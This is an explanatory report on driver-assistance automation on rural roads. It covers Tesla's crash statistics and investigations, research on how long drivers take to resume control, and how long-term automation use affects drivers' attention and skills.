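In October 2025, NHTSA opened a second investigation, into traffic violations. It initially covered about 2.88 million Teslas and followed reports that cars using Full Self-Driving had run red lights or driven into oncoming lanes, according to Sina's *288万辆特斯拉被调查* (2026). On a two-lane road without a median, a car that enters the oncoming lane can meet a lorry head-on at a closing speed of 110 mph.

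Jalopnik also mentions failures to stop at level crossings and for school buses, but doesn't say how many. Level crossings are a particular worry in rural areas, where many have no gates or lights and drivers must look along the track for a train. A train at 60 mph covers 270 m in ten seconds, so to cross safely a car must detect it from far away and to the side. Stopping reliably at crossings with barriers would be weak evidence that a car can do this.

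So far the system has only provisional approvals in Europe. When existing regulations do not cover a technology, EU rules let a national authority approve it provisionally for use in its own country, and other countries can choose to accept that approval. An approval does not show how well the system copes with narrow lanes and tight bends, where older lane-keeping systems struggled in Spain.

### Tesla's crash rates

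Tesla defends its systems partly with crash statistics that it compiles itself. In its Vehicle Safety Report, the company claimed that its cars were far safer with Autopilot on than without it, and the US District Court for the Southern District of Florida mentions this claim among the evidence. Tesla compares crashes per mile driven, which is the right place to start, but the miles driven with Autopilot on come from different roads than the miles driven without it.

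The British death rates given earlier show how much that can matter. Motorways had 1.3 deaths per billion vehicle miles, and other rural roads had 6.3. Suppose that a system has no effect on safety at all, and that people do 80% of their automated miles on motorways and 20% on rural roads, while for manual miles the shares are reversed. The rates would be:

automated: 0.8 × 1.3 + 0.2 × 6.3 = 2.3

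manual: 0.2 × 1.3 + 0.8 × 6.3 = 5.3

The system would appear to cut deaths by more than half, although it prevented none. These shares are invented, and Tesla's figures cover crashes rather than deaths, but the comparison would be biased in the same direction wherever drivers prefer to use automation on easier roads. The same average could also result from a system that made motorways safer and county roads more dangerous.

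The automated crash rate also depends on the driver's corrections. If a driver brakes for a lorry that the car has missed, the trip counts as automated miles without a crash. The rate therefore measures the car and an attentive driver together, and it could get worse if drivers became less attentive, even with the same software.

Crashes involving Tesla's systems are hard to count. Near Key Largo, Autopilot switched itself off 1.65 seconds before the impact, so a count limited to crashes with the system on at impact would have left it out. Tesla has said that it counts any crash within five seconds of a switch-off, which would include this one. Incomplete data is a bigger problem. Tesla told NHTSA that limits in its internal data and labelling prevented it from uniformly identifying all crashes with Full Self-Driving on, and the agency believes that some crashes in the visibility investigation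 may have gone unreported as a result.

Outsiders cannot easily check the figures. After the Williston crash, investigators had to rely on Tesla and its proprietary software to read the car's data. They recommended that NHTSA require carmakers to report crashes and the miles driven with each system on, in a standard format. Those reports would yield a rural crash rate only if they also recorded the type of road. Separating highways from other roads would still group county roads with city streets, and US-27A could be counted in either category.

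Tesla could probably separate rural roads from others if it chose to. By 2017 its cars already used satellite positioning and commercial map data to identify the type of road they were on, and Autopilot set its top speed accordingly.

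## Experiments on taking back control

Unlike crash rates, experiments can separate the driver's performance from the car's, because researchers decide when the automation stops and then measure what the driver does. Nearly all of these experiments took place in simulators, and most gave the driver a warning, which drivers on a county road may not get.

### The stages of a takeover

Suppose a car is steering itself at 55 mph while the driver reads a message, and a chime sounds. The driver then has to:

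1. notice the chime;
2. look up at the road;
3. put hands on the wheel and a foot near the pedals;
4. work out what is happening, such as a tractor coming round a bend;
5. choose whether to brake, steer or do both;
6. act, and then steady the car in its lane.

These stages overlap, since drivers can move their hands while their eyes are still searching. Moving the arms can take longer than noticing and processing the warning, according to research cited in *Determinants of take-over time from automated driving* (Zhang, de Winter and colleagues, 2019).

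Most researchers define takeover time as the interval between the warning or hazard and the moment the driver first steers, brakes or presses a button. In many experiments, turning the steering wheel by 2 degrees or pressing the brake pedal by 10% is enough to count.

Two degrees is very little. The angle a driver needs for a bend is roughly the steering ratio times the wheelbase, divided by the bend's radius. For a car with a ratio of 15 and a wheelbase of 2.8 m, entering a bend of 200 m radius from a straight, that is

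15 × 2.8 ÷ 200 = 0.21 radians, or about 12 degrees.

A driver who has turned the wheel 2 degrees has therefore "taken over" with a sixth of the steering the bend requires.

Drivers take much longer to steady the car than to put their hands back on the wheel. In *Transition to manual*, Merat, Jamson and colleagues (2014) used a simulator to compare automation that switched off at regular intervals with automation that switched off after the driver had been looking away. Drivers steered more steadily after the predictable switch-off, but in both conditions they needed about 35 to 40 seconds to stabilise their position in the lane, during which a car at 55 mph travels 860 to 980 m. Unsteady steering does not necessarily take a car out of its lane and may do no harm on a straight motorway, but on a winding road the driver would have to steer through several bends before it settled.

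Drivers who are watching the road may still not understand the danger. In *Automation Expectation Mismatch*, Victor, Tivesten and colleagues (2018) had people supervise highly reliable automation on a test track for 30 minutes. The car then headed for an obstacle, either a stationary car or a bag, without braking. Of 76 drivers, 21 (28%) hit the obstacle while looking at it. Reminders had kept their eyes on the road and their hands on the wheel, and the researchers had told them about the system's limits. Victor and colleagues concluded that these drivers saw the obstacle but expected the car to deal with it.

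Drivers on a test track may assume that nobody would stage a real danger, so the 28% figure may be too high for public roads. The result is still a serious problem for driver monitoring, because a camera would have classed all 21 drivers as attentive.

### How long people take

Zhang and colleagues combined 129 experiments on Level 2 automation and above, with 4,556 participants and 520 average takeover times. The overall average was 2.72 seconds. Averages for individual conditions ranged from 0.69 to 19.79 seconds, and the slowest came from an experiment that gave drivers a 60-second countdown.

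The table shows the differences in time between two conditions tested in the same experiment, and how far a car travels in that time at 55 mph.

| Change in conditions | Change in average takeover time | Distance at 55 mph |
|---|---|---|
| More time available before the hazard or limit | +1.35 s | +33 m |
| Holding a device such as a phone | +1.33 s | +33 m |
| Eyes closed beforehand | +1.19 s | +29 m |
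| Other traffic present | +0.49 s | +12 m |
| A visual task without a handheld device | +0.29 s | +7 m |
| Being able to anticipate the request | −0.54 s | −13 m |
| A takeover request instead of none | −0.58 s | −14 m |
| Second takeover instead of first | −1.00 s | −25 m |
| A sound instead of a visual signal alone | −1.41 s | −35 m |

The figures for closed eyes, traffic, anticipation and sound each come from five or fewer experiments. Age had no consistent effect, even though one experiment compared groups with average ages of 20 and 70. Older drivers may react more slowly but take over sooner and more cautiously. Zhang and colleagues also recommend testing people over 80.

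A longer takeover time is not always worse. Drivers with time to spare check the mirrors and adjust their seating position before they take the wheel. Under pressure they respond faster, but some brake or steer dangerously hard. A short takeover time can therefore reflect an emergency rather than good preparation.

In *Takeover Time in Highly Automated Vehicles*, Eriksson and Stanton (2017) asked 26 people to resume control without time pressure, on a simulated motorway at 70 mph with no hazard ahead. The drivers took between 1.9 and 25.7 seconds. Eriksson and Stanton also reviewed 25 earlier experiments, whose average times had a mean of 2.96 seconds, according to Zhang and colleagues. A carmaker that allowed three seconds because that was the average would give many drivers too little time.

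The drivers who are slowest to take back control matter most, because they are the ones who crash. Average times give some indication of how slow these drivers are, since experiments with longer averages also had more variation between drivers. But averages can't show how often drivers fail to respond at all. Zhang and colleagues point out that researchers left drivers who didn't respond out of the reported averages, which makes the averages too low.

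Small samples add to this problem. Many experiments had about 20 participants, as did Schwarz, Brown and colleagues, in *Transfer from Highly Automated to Manual Control*, a simulator study at the University of Iowa. If one driver in 20 would fail to take over in time, the chance that a sample of 20 contains no such driver is

0.95²⁰ ≈ 36%.

More than a third of such experiments would miss a failure that affected 5% of drivers.

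### What simulators get wrong

Only five of the 129 experiments used a real car. Nobody can get hurt in a simulator, so drivers may feel less urgency and respond more slowly than they would on a road. Experiments on public roads, in which a hidden person drives a car that appears to be automated, have found faster responses than simulator experiments.

Other features of the experiments make people respond faster than they would on a real road. In 92 of the 129, each participant took part in more than one condition, and people respond about a second faster the second time. Participants also know that something is going to happen, unlike a motorist on an ordinary trip. Zhang and colleagues consider simulators more reliable for the direction of an effect than for its size in seconds, so it is reasonable to conclude that a handheld phone slows people down, but not that three seconds is enough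 to take back control on a real road.

*Examining Driver Takeover Decisions and Trust of AVs at Rural Intersections* (Morris, Schwieters and colleagues, 2026) cites a 2025 meta-analysis by Sekadakis and Yannis that associates heavier traffic with shorter takeover times and urgent requests with longer ones. The earlier review by Zhang and colleagues found the reverse in both cases. The two reviews may define urgency differently, since a request can sound urgent when no collision is imminent. Until someone reconciles the findings, the effect of traffic on takeovers is uncertain even on the roads that researchers have studied.

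### Three seconds and ten seconds at 55 mph

A car at 55 mph covers 24.6 metres a second, or about 74 m in three seconds and 246 m in ten. Three seconds is close to the average in Zhang and colleagues' review, which cites an earlier review of 17 studies that considered ten seconds adequate for a driver to take over.

The table adds the distance the car travels while the driver gets ready to the distance the driver then needs to brake, for three situations. It assumes dry paving, with gentle braking at 3 m/s² for the bend and the stop sign and hard braking at 7 m/s² for the tractor.

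| Situation | Distance to brake | Total if the driver takes 3 s | Total if the driver takes 10 s |
|---|---|---|---|
| Slow to 45 mph before a bend of 200 m radius | 33 m | 107 m | 279 m |
| Stop at a stop sign | 101 m | 175 m | 347 m |
| Stop for a tractor that has pulled out | 43 m | 117 m | 289 m |

If the request comes 100 m before the bend, the driver who needs three seconds takes over with 26 m to go. That is slightly too late to slow to 45 mph, so the car enters the bend at about 47 mph, which is uncomfortable but probably manageable. The driver who needs ten seconds takes over 146 m into the bend, and whether the car stays on the road until then depends on whether the automation keeps steering.

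At a junction without signals, a driver joining a 55 mph highway has to stop, then look about 184 m along the road in each direction for a gap in the traffic. Someone who has just looked up from a phone has no memory of which vehicles were approaching, and may pull out too soon even after braking in time. This danger largely disappears if the car stops at the sign and stays there until the driver is ready.

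### Failures without a warning

In a silent failure, the automation makes a mistake or stops steering without alerting the driver. Satellite errors, misread lines and missed vehicles can all cause one. Only 34 of the 520 average takeover times in Zhang and colleagues' review, or 7%, came from conditions without a takeover request.

When researchers tested both conditions in the same experiment, drivers were 0.58 seconds slower to take over without a request than with one. Across all the experiments, the 34 take-over times without a request averaged 2.40 seconds, compared with 2.75 seconds for the others. This second comparison is misleading because experiments without a request more often involved partial automation, in which participants were supposed to be watching the road already.

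Even that figure probably understates the delay on a rural road. In experiments, researchers measure the delay from the moment a hazard appears, and the hazard is often as obvious as a crashed car in the lane. A gradual drift has no such clear starting point. If a car drifts sideways at 0.1 metres a second, it takes eight seconds to cross the 0.8-metre margin of a normal lane, but the driver may not notice for the first five.

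A bend leaves much less time. Suppose the steering quits just as the road begins to curve with a radius of 200 m, and the car goes straight on. It is 0.8 m off its path after

√(2 × 200 × 0.8) ≈ 18 m,

which takes 0.73 seconds at 55 mph. The fastest average in all 129 experiments was 0.69 seconds. Almost nobody who had let go of the wheel could keep that car in its lane.

Drivers already holding the wheel might take back control better, but Zhang and colleagues excluded experiments that required this. Morris and colleagues cite a 2024 experiment by Yamani and others in which people with their hands and feet off the controls slowed down less consistently than those who kept them on. On a winding road, keeping hands on the wheel may therefore help more than a better alarm, provided the driver is also ready to steer.

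Some cars give only a visual warning, such as the dashboard symbol in the BMW tested around Valencia. The review suggests that drivers respond well over a second later to a visual signal alone than to a sound, and a driver watching the bend may not see the symbol at all.

### Darkness, gravel and oncoming traffic

Zhang and colleagues examined 18 variables, none of which distinguishes rural roads from motorways or covers darkness or the road surface. They recorded whether drivers had to take over on a curve, but grouped curves with roadworks and braking vehicles. They list driving speed among the factors they did not examine that might affect takeover times.

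The closest comparison of road types is a 2024 experiment by Du and others, which Morris and colleagues summarise. Drivers took over faster on simulated city streets than on simulated highways when they had to keep the car in its lane. When they had to change lanes, the times were similar. This suggests that road type can matter, but a simulated highway has little in common with a narrow lane between hedges.

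At night, a driver may see an obstacle too late to take over and stop. Suppose dipped headlights reveal an unlit trailer 60 m ahead, which is 2.4 seconds away at 55 mph. A driver who needed the average 2.72 seconds to take over would hit it before braking. Zhang and colleagues' statistical model predicts 1.62 seconds for an urgent takeover under partial automation with an audible warning. That would leave 20 m for braking, and the car would still hit the trailer at about 40 mph. Someone driving manually at 55 mph would also struggle to stop, so a safe system would have to drive more slowly at night wherever its sensors did not reach much farther than the headlights.

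On gravel roads, drivers get a late warning on a surface where sudden braking or steering can make the car slide. If two vehicles approached each other at 40 mph each, and the automation in one asked for help when it detected the other 50 m away, the detection range of the Ohio vans on a test track, they would meet 1.4 seconds later. The driver would have to move over within that time without making the car slide.

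None of these experiments measured how ordinary drivers take over on gravel or on an unmarked road at night. The distances are therefore the best available guide, but they depend on takeover times measured in easier conditions.

### Rural junctions in an online survey

Morris and colleagues at the University of Minnesota found no earlier research on how rural junction designs affect drivers' trust in Level 3 vehicles or their decisions to take over. They recorded videos in a driving simulator, where a hidden person drove so that the car appeared to drive itself. In an online survey, 271 American drivers watched the car go through a conventional junction, a roundabout, roadworks and two J-turns. At a J-turn, drivers from a side road turn right onto a divided highway and make a U-turn farther along, instead of crossing all the traffic at once.

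After each video, the participants said whether they would have preferred to take over. About 60% said yes, and the type of junction made no significant difference.

| Scene | Would take over, with traffic | Would take over, without traffic |
|---|---|---|
| Conventional junction | 62.9% | 56.6% |
| J-turns and roundabout | 61.4% | 59.5% |
| Roadworks | 57.5% | 62.2% |

Rural residents trusted the car 0.77 points less than urban residents did on a seven-point scale, although only 46 participants lived in rural areas. People who had driven through a J-turn before trusted the car more than those who had not.

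Morris and colleagues worry that drivers who take over at junctions may lose the benefit of an automated system that chooses safe gaps in traffic better than they do. That benefit depends on the system. Iowa's shuttle completed its hardest left turn without human help on only half of its final 20 drives, so a passenger who wanted a human to take over there would have been right about half the time.

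The survey recorded people's stated preferences after they had watched the whole manoeuvre from a chair. It cannot show how quickly they would take over or whether they would then choose a safe gap. Morris and colleagues recommend a follow-up in the simulator to measure takeover times.

### Where Ohio's drivers were looking

Ohio University studied takeovers on real rural roads during the trial near Athens. The driver of the Chrysler Pacifica wore glasses with cameras that tracked the pupils and recorded the view ahead. A passenger logged the time, place and reason for each disengagement. Researchers examined the five seconds before and after each disengagement at 25 frames a second. They used software to determine whether the driver was looking through the windscreen, at a mirror, at the speedometer or at the central screen.

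DriveOhio reports that the driver spent most of those ten seconds looking outside, about equally at other vehicles and at the surroundings. The driver was usually already looking at whatever caused the disengagement. The recordings also helped identify cases where the van had stopped or steered unexpectedly.

This is useful evidence that a trained driver can anticipate many failures, but it does not measure how well. The researchers published no takeover times and had no comparison group of ordinary motorists. They also started from takeovers that had happened, so their data would leave out any hazard the driver missed unless it led to a takeover. The test-track crashes also showed that drivers can look at a hazard without being about to react to it.

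The team's own count gives some idea of how often the driver had to act. The last column assumes that each run covered the whole route.

| Route | Runs | Takeovers | Average per run | Miles per takeover |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Green (well-marked country roads) | 11 | 39 | 3.55 | 2.4 |
| Red (hills and trees) | 9 | 71 | 7.89 | 2.6 |
| Blue (partly in town) | 16 | 152 | 9.50 | 1.4 |

The Red Route had more than twice as many takeovers per run as the Green Route, but it was also about two and a half times as long, so the two had nearly the same number per mile. The driver was busiest on the route through town.

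In a discussion at the end of the trial, one driver said he was more comfortable on the rural roads because he knew where the positioning would fail, such as under trees, and there was less to hit. His colleague also preferred those roads at low speed, but thought losing an accurate position at high speed could be dangerous. The first driver also admitted paying less attention on a route after several successful runs. A motorist would be at least as likely to relax and, not knowing how satellite positioning works, would have little idea where to start watching again.

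The van also sometimes braked hard when the driver switched the automation back on after a takeover. On a two-lane road with a lorry close behind, this braking could be more dangerous than the problem that led to the takeover.

### Better and earlier warnings

Adding a sound or vibration is the easiest improvement. In three NHTSA experiments, on takeover requests at Levels 2 and 3 and on prompts for distracted drivers at Level 2, the most effective methods included a non-visual signal. Zhang and colleagues' comparison suggests that this makes takeovers 1.41 seconds faster than a visual signal alone, although their larger statistical model puts the benefit of sound at only about half a second. A car at 55 mph travels 12 m in that time.

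The content of the warning may matter on difficult roads. Morris and colleagues cite a 2019 experiment by Brandenburg and Chuang in which telling drivers how and when to steer or brake helped them with complex road layouts and short time limits. Before a blind bend, "Brake, sharp left" would be more useful than a chime. However, the car can give that instruction only if it has information about the bend, and in many of the failures that matter most it would not.

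They also cite a 2024 experiment by Talukder and others in which sending the takeover request to the driver's own phone shortened takeovers and improved the driving afterwards. This makes sense for drivers who are already looking at their phones, but they have to put the phone down before steering, and holding a device was among the largest causes of delay. Zhang and colleagues suggest mounting the display in the car instead.

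Warning drivers earlier would help more than improving the warning sound. Drivers who were given more time to take over took 1.35 seconds longer on average to do so. If a car gave its warning five seconds earlier and the driver spent 1.35 of those seconds getting ready, more than three and a half seconds would remain for checking the road and slowing down. Zhang and colleagues therefore recommend sensors that detect problems farther ahead, rather than new kinds of warning that save a fraction of a second.

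On a rural road, the car often can't detect the problem that early. A map can give the position of a bend 279 m ahead, and Iowa's engineers used virtual signs this way to slow the shuttle, but no map shows where snow has covered the edge line this morning or that a tractor is about to leave a field. If a system warned the driver whenever there might be trouble ahead, the warnings would be almost constant on a winding road, and drivers would learn to ignore them.

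### Displaying the system's confidence

A car could also continuously show how well its automation is working, so that the driver is prepared before a takeover becomes urgent. Ohio's test drivers wanted this because the software gave them no feedback about its state. The team built its own display, which included a light showing whether the van had detected a traffic signal correctly.

The benefit is plausible because people take over about half a second faster when they can anticipate the request. The idea also suits satellite positioning because a receiver can estimate its own error, as it did on Iowa's Drive 73. A driver without a co-pilot would have to look away from the road to read that estimate on a screen, so a vibration or a change in sound might work better.

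Confidence is harder to measure for a camera. A network that has mistaken a tar seam for a painted line may assign high confidence to that detection, and the display would stay green while the car left its lane. Drivers might then be worse off than with no display, because the green display would reassure them.

Many interface experiments also measure trust, which is the wrong outcome for this purpose. Morris and colleagues describe work by Kim and others in which telling drivers about the car's manoeuvres increased their trust, and work by Huang and others in which more visual information did the same. Trust is useful to a carmaker that wants people to use its system, but the driver at Key Largo already trusted his car too much. A good display for rural roads would sometimes have to reduce trust, and the way to test it would be to make the system fail and see which drivers take over.

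### Shared steering and slowing down

With shared steering, the automation gradually reduces its force on the wheel as the driver begins to steer. This could help at a planned handover in a bend, where a sudden release would leave the driver to find the right steering angle unaided. It might also shorten the unsettled period that Merat and colleagues observed, though that would need testing. But it works only if the automation has detected the road correctly. If it is following the wrong edge, any force it keeps on the wheel opposes the driver's correction. The driver must be able to override it easily, as drivers of the Ohio vans could by steering, braking or pressing a button.

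Slowing down before a handover depends less on why the system needs help. Suppose a car at 55 mph requests a takeover and immediately brakes at 2 m/s² until it reaches 35 mph, which takes 4.5 seconds and 90 m. A driver who takes ten seconds to respond gains control 176 m after the request, compared with 246 m if the car had stayed at 55 mph. Stopping gently then takes 41 m instead of 101 m, so the total distance from request to stop falls from 347 m to 217 m.

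The same reduction in speed, from 55 to 35 mph, cuts the sideways acceleration needed on a bend of 200 m radius from 3.0 to 1.2 m/s², so a clumsy first attempt at steering is less likely to take the car off the road. A cautious system would slow the car before it was clear that the driver had to take over, which would also give the driver more time in some silent failures.

The drawback of slowing down is its effect on the traffic behind. A car that brakes for no visible reason on an unlit 55 mph road may surprise the next driver, and one that brakes at every worn line will build up a queue of drivers waiting to overtake. Existing systems may also not stay on at lower speeds. In the cars that López and colleagues tested, slowing to 35 mph would itself have switched off the automated steering.

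## What months of automated driving do to attention and skill

A takeover experiment usually lasts an hour or two, while a driver on a county road may have used automation every working day for months. Long use could affect drivers in four ways, which people often confuse. Drivers may watch the road less, overestimate what the car can handle, or lose skills for lack of practice. Those who have had automation from the start may never learn those skills.

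These effects need different remedies. An alarm can make an inattentive driver look up within seconds, but it cannot teach anyone to judge a gap in 55 mph traffic. The effects also differ in how easy they are to detect. *AI as Teammate* (2026), a paper on medical training, uses "de-skilling" only for the loss of a skill a person once had, and describes it as the most visible kind of harm because earlier assessments show what the person could do. But most drivers pass one test when young and never take another, so there is seldom an earlier result to compare with.

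### Four weeks with a Volvo

In the best-known trial of growing reliance, researchers from IIHS and the Massachusetts Institute of Technology lent a Volvo S90 to ten volunteers and filmed all their trips (Reagan, Teoh and colleagues, 2021, *Disengagement from driving when using automation during a 4-week field trial*). The car had Pilot Assist, a partial automation system, and adaptive cruise control, which manages speed but does not steer. The longer people used Pilot Assist, the more likely they were to take both hands off the wheel or handle a phone. With cruise control alone, they were no more disengaged than when driving manually.

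IIHS's *Drivers let their focus slip as they get used to partial automation* (2020) originally reported that drivers who were used to Pilot Assist were 12 times as likely to take both hands off the wheel when using it as in manual driving. The researchers then found errors in their video coding, and the corrected announcement says 17 times as likely as at the beginning of the study. That comparison is probably wrong, because a later analysis of the same ten drivers found odds 17.4 times those of manual driving, but 9.6 times those of the first two weeks with Pilot Assist.

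That later analysis, *Rinse and repeat* (Reagan, Cicchino and colleagues, 2024), added 19 drivers to the original ten, who form group A. Groups B and C drove the same two cars after software updates that kept the automatic steering on more continuously. For group C, the updates also made the warnings to hold the wheel more insistent. The table gives the share of time that drivers spent on a phone, the car's controls, food, grooming or other objects. It covers only driving at more than 25 mph on motorways and similar roads.

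| Group | Hours with Pilot Assist, weeks 1–2 | Hours, weeks 3–4 | Distracted with Pilot Assist, weeks 1–2 | Weeks 3–4 | Distracted in manual driving, weeks 1–2 | Weeks 3–4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A (10 drivers) | 1.6 | 1.0 | 5.7% | 18.8% | 12.1% | 16.8% |
| B (10 drivers) | 2.4 | 0.6 | 7.4% | 24.7% | 12.8% | 9.6% |
| C (9 drivers) | 18.0 | 7.9 | 31.8% | 33.7% | 15.2% | 18.7% |

Groups A and B were cautious at first and less distracted with Pilot Assist than without it. By the second fortnight, their distraction with the system on had more than tripled. But the ten drivers in group A used Pilot Assist for a total of only one hour in those two weeks. They had both hands off the wheel for 6.2% of that hour, and the 17-fold figure is based on those less than four minutes. Its 95% confidence interval runs from 3.4 to 88, so an increase is credible, but the multiple itself means very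 little.

Group C provided much more data and showed a different pattern. Its drivers were distracted for about a third of their time with Pilot Assist from the first fortnight, and this barely changed. The published version, *Behavior change associated with using partial automation* (Reagan, Cicchino and colleagues, 2025), suggests that heavy use on roads where the system performs well may have led to distraction sooner. If so, a long-distance motorway commuter could become this distracted within days.

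### How drivers learn the warnings

Drivers also learn how long they can ignore the road before the car warns them. Mueller, Gershon and colleagues (2024), in *Finding windows of opportunity*, gave 14 people who had never used partial automation a 2020 Tesla Model 3 for a month. The participants drove 12,161 miles with Autopilot on and received 3,858 reminders to hold the wheel. They responded to 98% of these at the first, silent stage.

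Between the first and fourth weeks, the estimated rate of these silent reminders rose from 262 to 331 per 1,000 miles, while the rate of reminders that escalated to a sound or beyond fell from 4.2 to 1.5. Around the silent reminders, the share of time drivers had no hands on the wheel grew by 33 percentage points, and the share they spent looking away from both the road and the car's display grew by nine. Drivers also took their hands off again about a second sooner after a reminder ended. They had learned to respond just before the reminders escalated, and did other things in between.

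The first stage of the warning, a silent reminder shown only on the central screen, drew drivers' eyes away from the road, which matters when the road is narrow. Drivers spent 77% of the time looking at the road before a reminder and 56% during it. The reminders lasted three seconds on average.

Four of the 14 drivers ignored the warnings long enough for the car to slow down and lock them out of Autopilot for the rest of the trip. This happened 16 times, 12 of them with the same driver. That makes George McGee's 23 lockouts in about three months before the Key Largo crash seem less unusual, although a sample of 14 is too small to establish how common such drivers are.

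### What regular users believe

A driver can look away despite knowing that the car might fail, or because the car seems able to manage alone. Mueller, Cicchino and Calvanelli (2024) surveyed 604 people by phone and online to find out what owners thought, and reported the results in *Habits, attitudes, and expectations of regular users of partial driving automation systems*. IIHS had released the main results in *Despite warnings, many people treat partially automated vehicles as self-driving* (2022).

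| System | Users surveyed | Comfortable treating it as self-driving |
|---|---|---|
| General Motors Super Cruise | 200 | 53% |
| Tesla Autopilot | 202 | 42% |
| Nissan ProPILOT Assist | 202 | 12% |

The gap between Nissan's users and the others is much too large to be due to chance. The design of the systems probably explains part of it, since General Motors intends Super Cruise for hands-off driving. The owners also differ, and someone who wants a car that drives itself may be more likely to choose a Tesla. The survey cannot separate the two explanations.

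A driver can also be comfortable treating a car as self-driving without believing that it is, as McGee's case showed. But users of all three systems said they were more likely to do other things while the system was on, and many with Super Cruise or Autopilot thought they could do those things better and more often. Their answers reflect a belief about the car's ability as well as a habit. None of the published percentages are broken down by road type, so motorways are not separated from roads with farm entrances.

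### Whether automation makes drivers less tired

Supporters of partial automation reasonably argue that it makes driving less of a strain and leaves people fresher for the difficult parts. A driver who reaches a county road after three hours of automated motorway driving might be more alert than one who has steered the whole way.

*Driver behavior while using Level 2 vehicle automation* (Cooper, Crabtree and colleagues, 2023) reports on thirty people who commuted on interstates around Salt Lake City for six to eight weeks in cars with partial automation. To allow a fair comparison, the drivers had to leave the automation off one randomly chosen day a week, and researchers taped over the part of the video picture that showed whether it was on. They coded 297 hours of video for yawning, heavy eyelids and other signs.

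Drivers looked more tired with automation on than when they chose to drive manually, but not significantly more tired than on days when they had to drive manually. Their total time on texting, calls, the radio and similar tasks followed the same pattern. People may turn automation on when the road is easy or they are already tired, and turn it off when traffic demands their attention. If a study compares automated driving only with manual driving that people chose, as both analyses of the Volvo trial did, some of the difference it finds could come from these choices rather than from automation.

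These results weaken the claim that automation makes drivers tired, but they don't show that it refreshes them, because fatigue was no lower with automation than on the control days. The trips were also commutes, and many were perhaps too short to tire anyone, so they provide little evidence about fatigue at the end of a long journey.

### Whether experience improves trust

Experience can also make trust more accurate. Drivers in Cooper's study used automation less as traffic, bad weather and roadworks made driving harder. Reagan and colleagues describe research by McDonnell and others in which, after six weeks of practice, drivers' mental workload with automation had fallen on a simple interstate but not on a complex one, so they seem to have relaxed only on the simpler road. Wang and Zhou (2026), in *Driver Takeovers and Longitudinal Responses Analysis from Naturalistic Driving*, found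 that in 65.6% of the takeovers they studied that involved braking or steering, the driver had begun to act before the system switched off. However, data on takeovers don't include hazards that nobody noticed.

Other evidence suggests the opposite. Among Cooper's drivers who received any warnings, the warnings became more frequent over the weeks. In the simulator study *The Dynamics of Attention across Automated and Manual Driving Modes* (2026), people with more trust in the automation monitored it less.

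Both findings make sense if drivers learn from the failures they see. Light traffic and a thunderstorm look different, and a few jerky corrections in heavy rain teach a driver to be careful there. A motorway offers few lessons about blind bends. Suppose a system needs rescuing once in 10,000 miles on motorways and once in 50 miles on winding country roads. A driver who has covered 5,000 motorway miles has a chance of

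e^(−5,000 ÷ 10,000) ≈ 61%

of never having seen it fail. On the next 20 miles of winding road, the chance of at least one failure is

1 − e^(−20 ÷ 50) ≈ 33%.

The failure rates are invented, but the problem doesn't depend on their exact values. This driver's trust would be quite accurate for the motorway but badly wrong a few miles after the exit. López and colleagues had a similar worry about moderately winding roads, except that there the misleading experience came from the same road.

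### Loss of practised driving skill

There is much less evidence that drivers forget how to drive. In interviews for *(Mis-)use of standard Autopilot and Full Self-Driving (FSD) Beta*, some Tesla users described discomfort, fear or a loss of control when they had to drive manually. One said, "I used to be very comfortable driving on my own." Another was so frightened on a road trip in a friend's ordinary car that they felt unable to look away from the road.

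These are reports of feelings, and the second person may have been driving well, since driving requires watching the road. Fear could make a driver slow down sensibly or oversteer in a bend. To learn whether skill has declined, researchers would have to test people's manual driving, let some of them use automation for a year or more, and test everyone again.

The Volvo trial was too short and involved too little automated driving to show whether months of automation weaken driving skill. Group A used Pilot Assist for about 7% of its recorded hours and group C for 35%, so drivers in both groups still did most of their own steering and had little reason to lose the skill.

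Airline pilots have used automation for much longer. Casner and colleagues (2014), in *The Retention of Manual Flying Skills in the Automated Cockpit*, tested 16 of them in a Boeing 747-400 simulator with different amounts of automation. Their instrument scanning and handling of the controls were a little rusty but largely intact. They had more trouble with mental tasks, such as keeping track of the aircraft's position without a map display, working out the next navigation step and recognising an instrument failure.

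If drivers follow the same pattern as pilots, they will still be able to steer after years of automation but may be slower to choose a speed for a blind bend or to expect a tractor at a field entrance. This is plausible because pilots and drivers both stop making small decisions when a machine makes them first. The comparison has limits, because pilots practise failures in simulators, while few motorists have any further training after their test. Most motorists, however, still park, turn at junctions and drive through towns themselves, which keeps some of their judgement in use.

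The best-known aviation accident attributed to skill loss is better evidence of missing training. Air France Flight 447 stalled and fell into the Atlantic in 2009 after its automation handed control to the crew. *Collaborative Work with Highly Automated Marine Navigation Systems* cites it as an example of skill degradation. But the contributing cause it quotes from the accident report is the absence of any training in flying the aircraft by hand at high altitude, so the crew had never practised the skill they supposedly lost.

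Satellite navigation is closer to motorists' everyday experience. Dahmani and Bohbot (2020), in *Habitual use of GPS negatively impacts spatial memory during self-guided navigation*, tested 50 regular drivers. Those who had relied more on satellite navigation had worse spatial memory when finding their own way in a virtual environment. The researchers retested 13 of the drivers three years later, and spatial memory had declined most in those who had used satellite navigation most in the meantime.

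The study had only thirteen participants and did not randomly assign them to use or avoid navigation. Remembering a route also has little in common with steering round a bend. The study is most relevant to a driver whose map and mobile signal fail together on unsigned lanes. That driver has to work out the way while taking back control of the car, and may be out of practice at both.

### Skills that were never learned

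Experienced drivers have manual skills that they could lose, but a teenager who learns in a car that steers itself may have none to fall back on. Wada (2019), in *Simultaneous Achievement of Driver Assistance and Skill Development*, warned that excessive use of driver assistance can impede the development of driving skill.

Srivastava, Ouyang and colleagues (2026), in *Proximal State Nudging*, explain how this can happen. Ordinary shared control combines the learner's choice of action with that of an expert program:

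shared control = α × expert + (1 − α) × learner,

where α, between 0 and 1, is the program's share. If α is high, a learner who steers much too late may still get round the bend, and conclude that the steering was right. The learner receives the reward for a good turn without having made one.

Their alternative estimates how much better the learner would do in each situation with help than without it. A small difference means that the situation is either already easy for the learner or too hard even with help. The program guides the learner towards situations where the difference is large, and reduces its help there. In tests with 60 learners on simulated racing and parallel parking, this method improved unassisted skill up to seven times as much as ordinary shared control did. Learners who used it also had half as many collisions as people who practised alone.

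The sevenfold figure compares two kinds of assistance, so it does not show that ordinary assistance made anyone worse. A ratio can also be large simply because the smaller gain was close to zero. Wada studied another kind of assistance, which applied forces to the steering wheel during reverse parking, and showed that it could reduce a driver's workload and still leave the driver more skilled afterwards. Steering assistance therefore does not have to prevent learning, but carmakers design partial automation for comfort and have little reason to design it to improve drivers' skills.

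### What motorway automation leaves unpractised

None of these studies measured how well habitual users of automation drive on narrow lanes or gravel, or judge gaps at country junctions, so what follows is inference.

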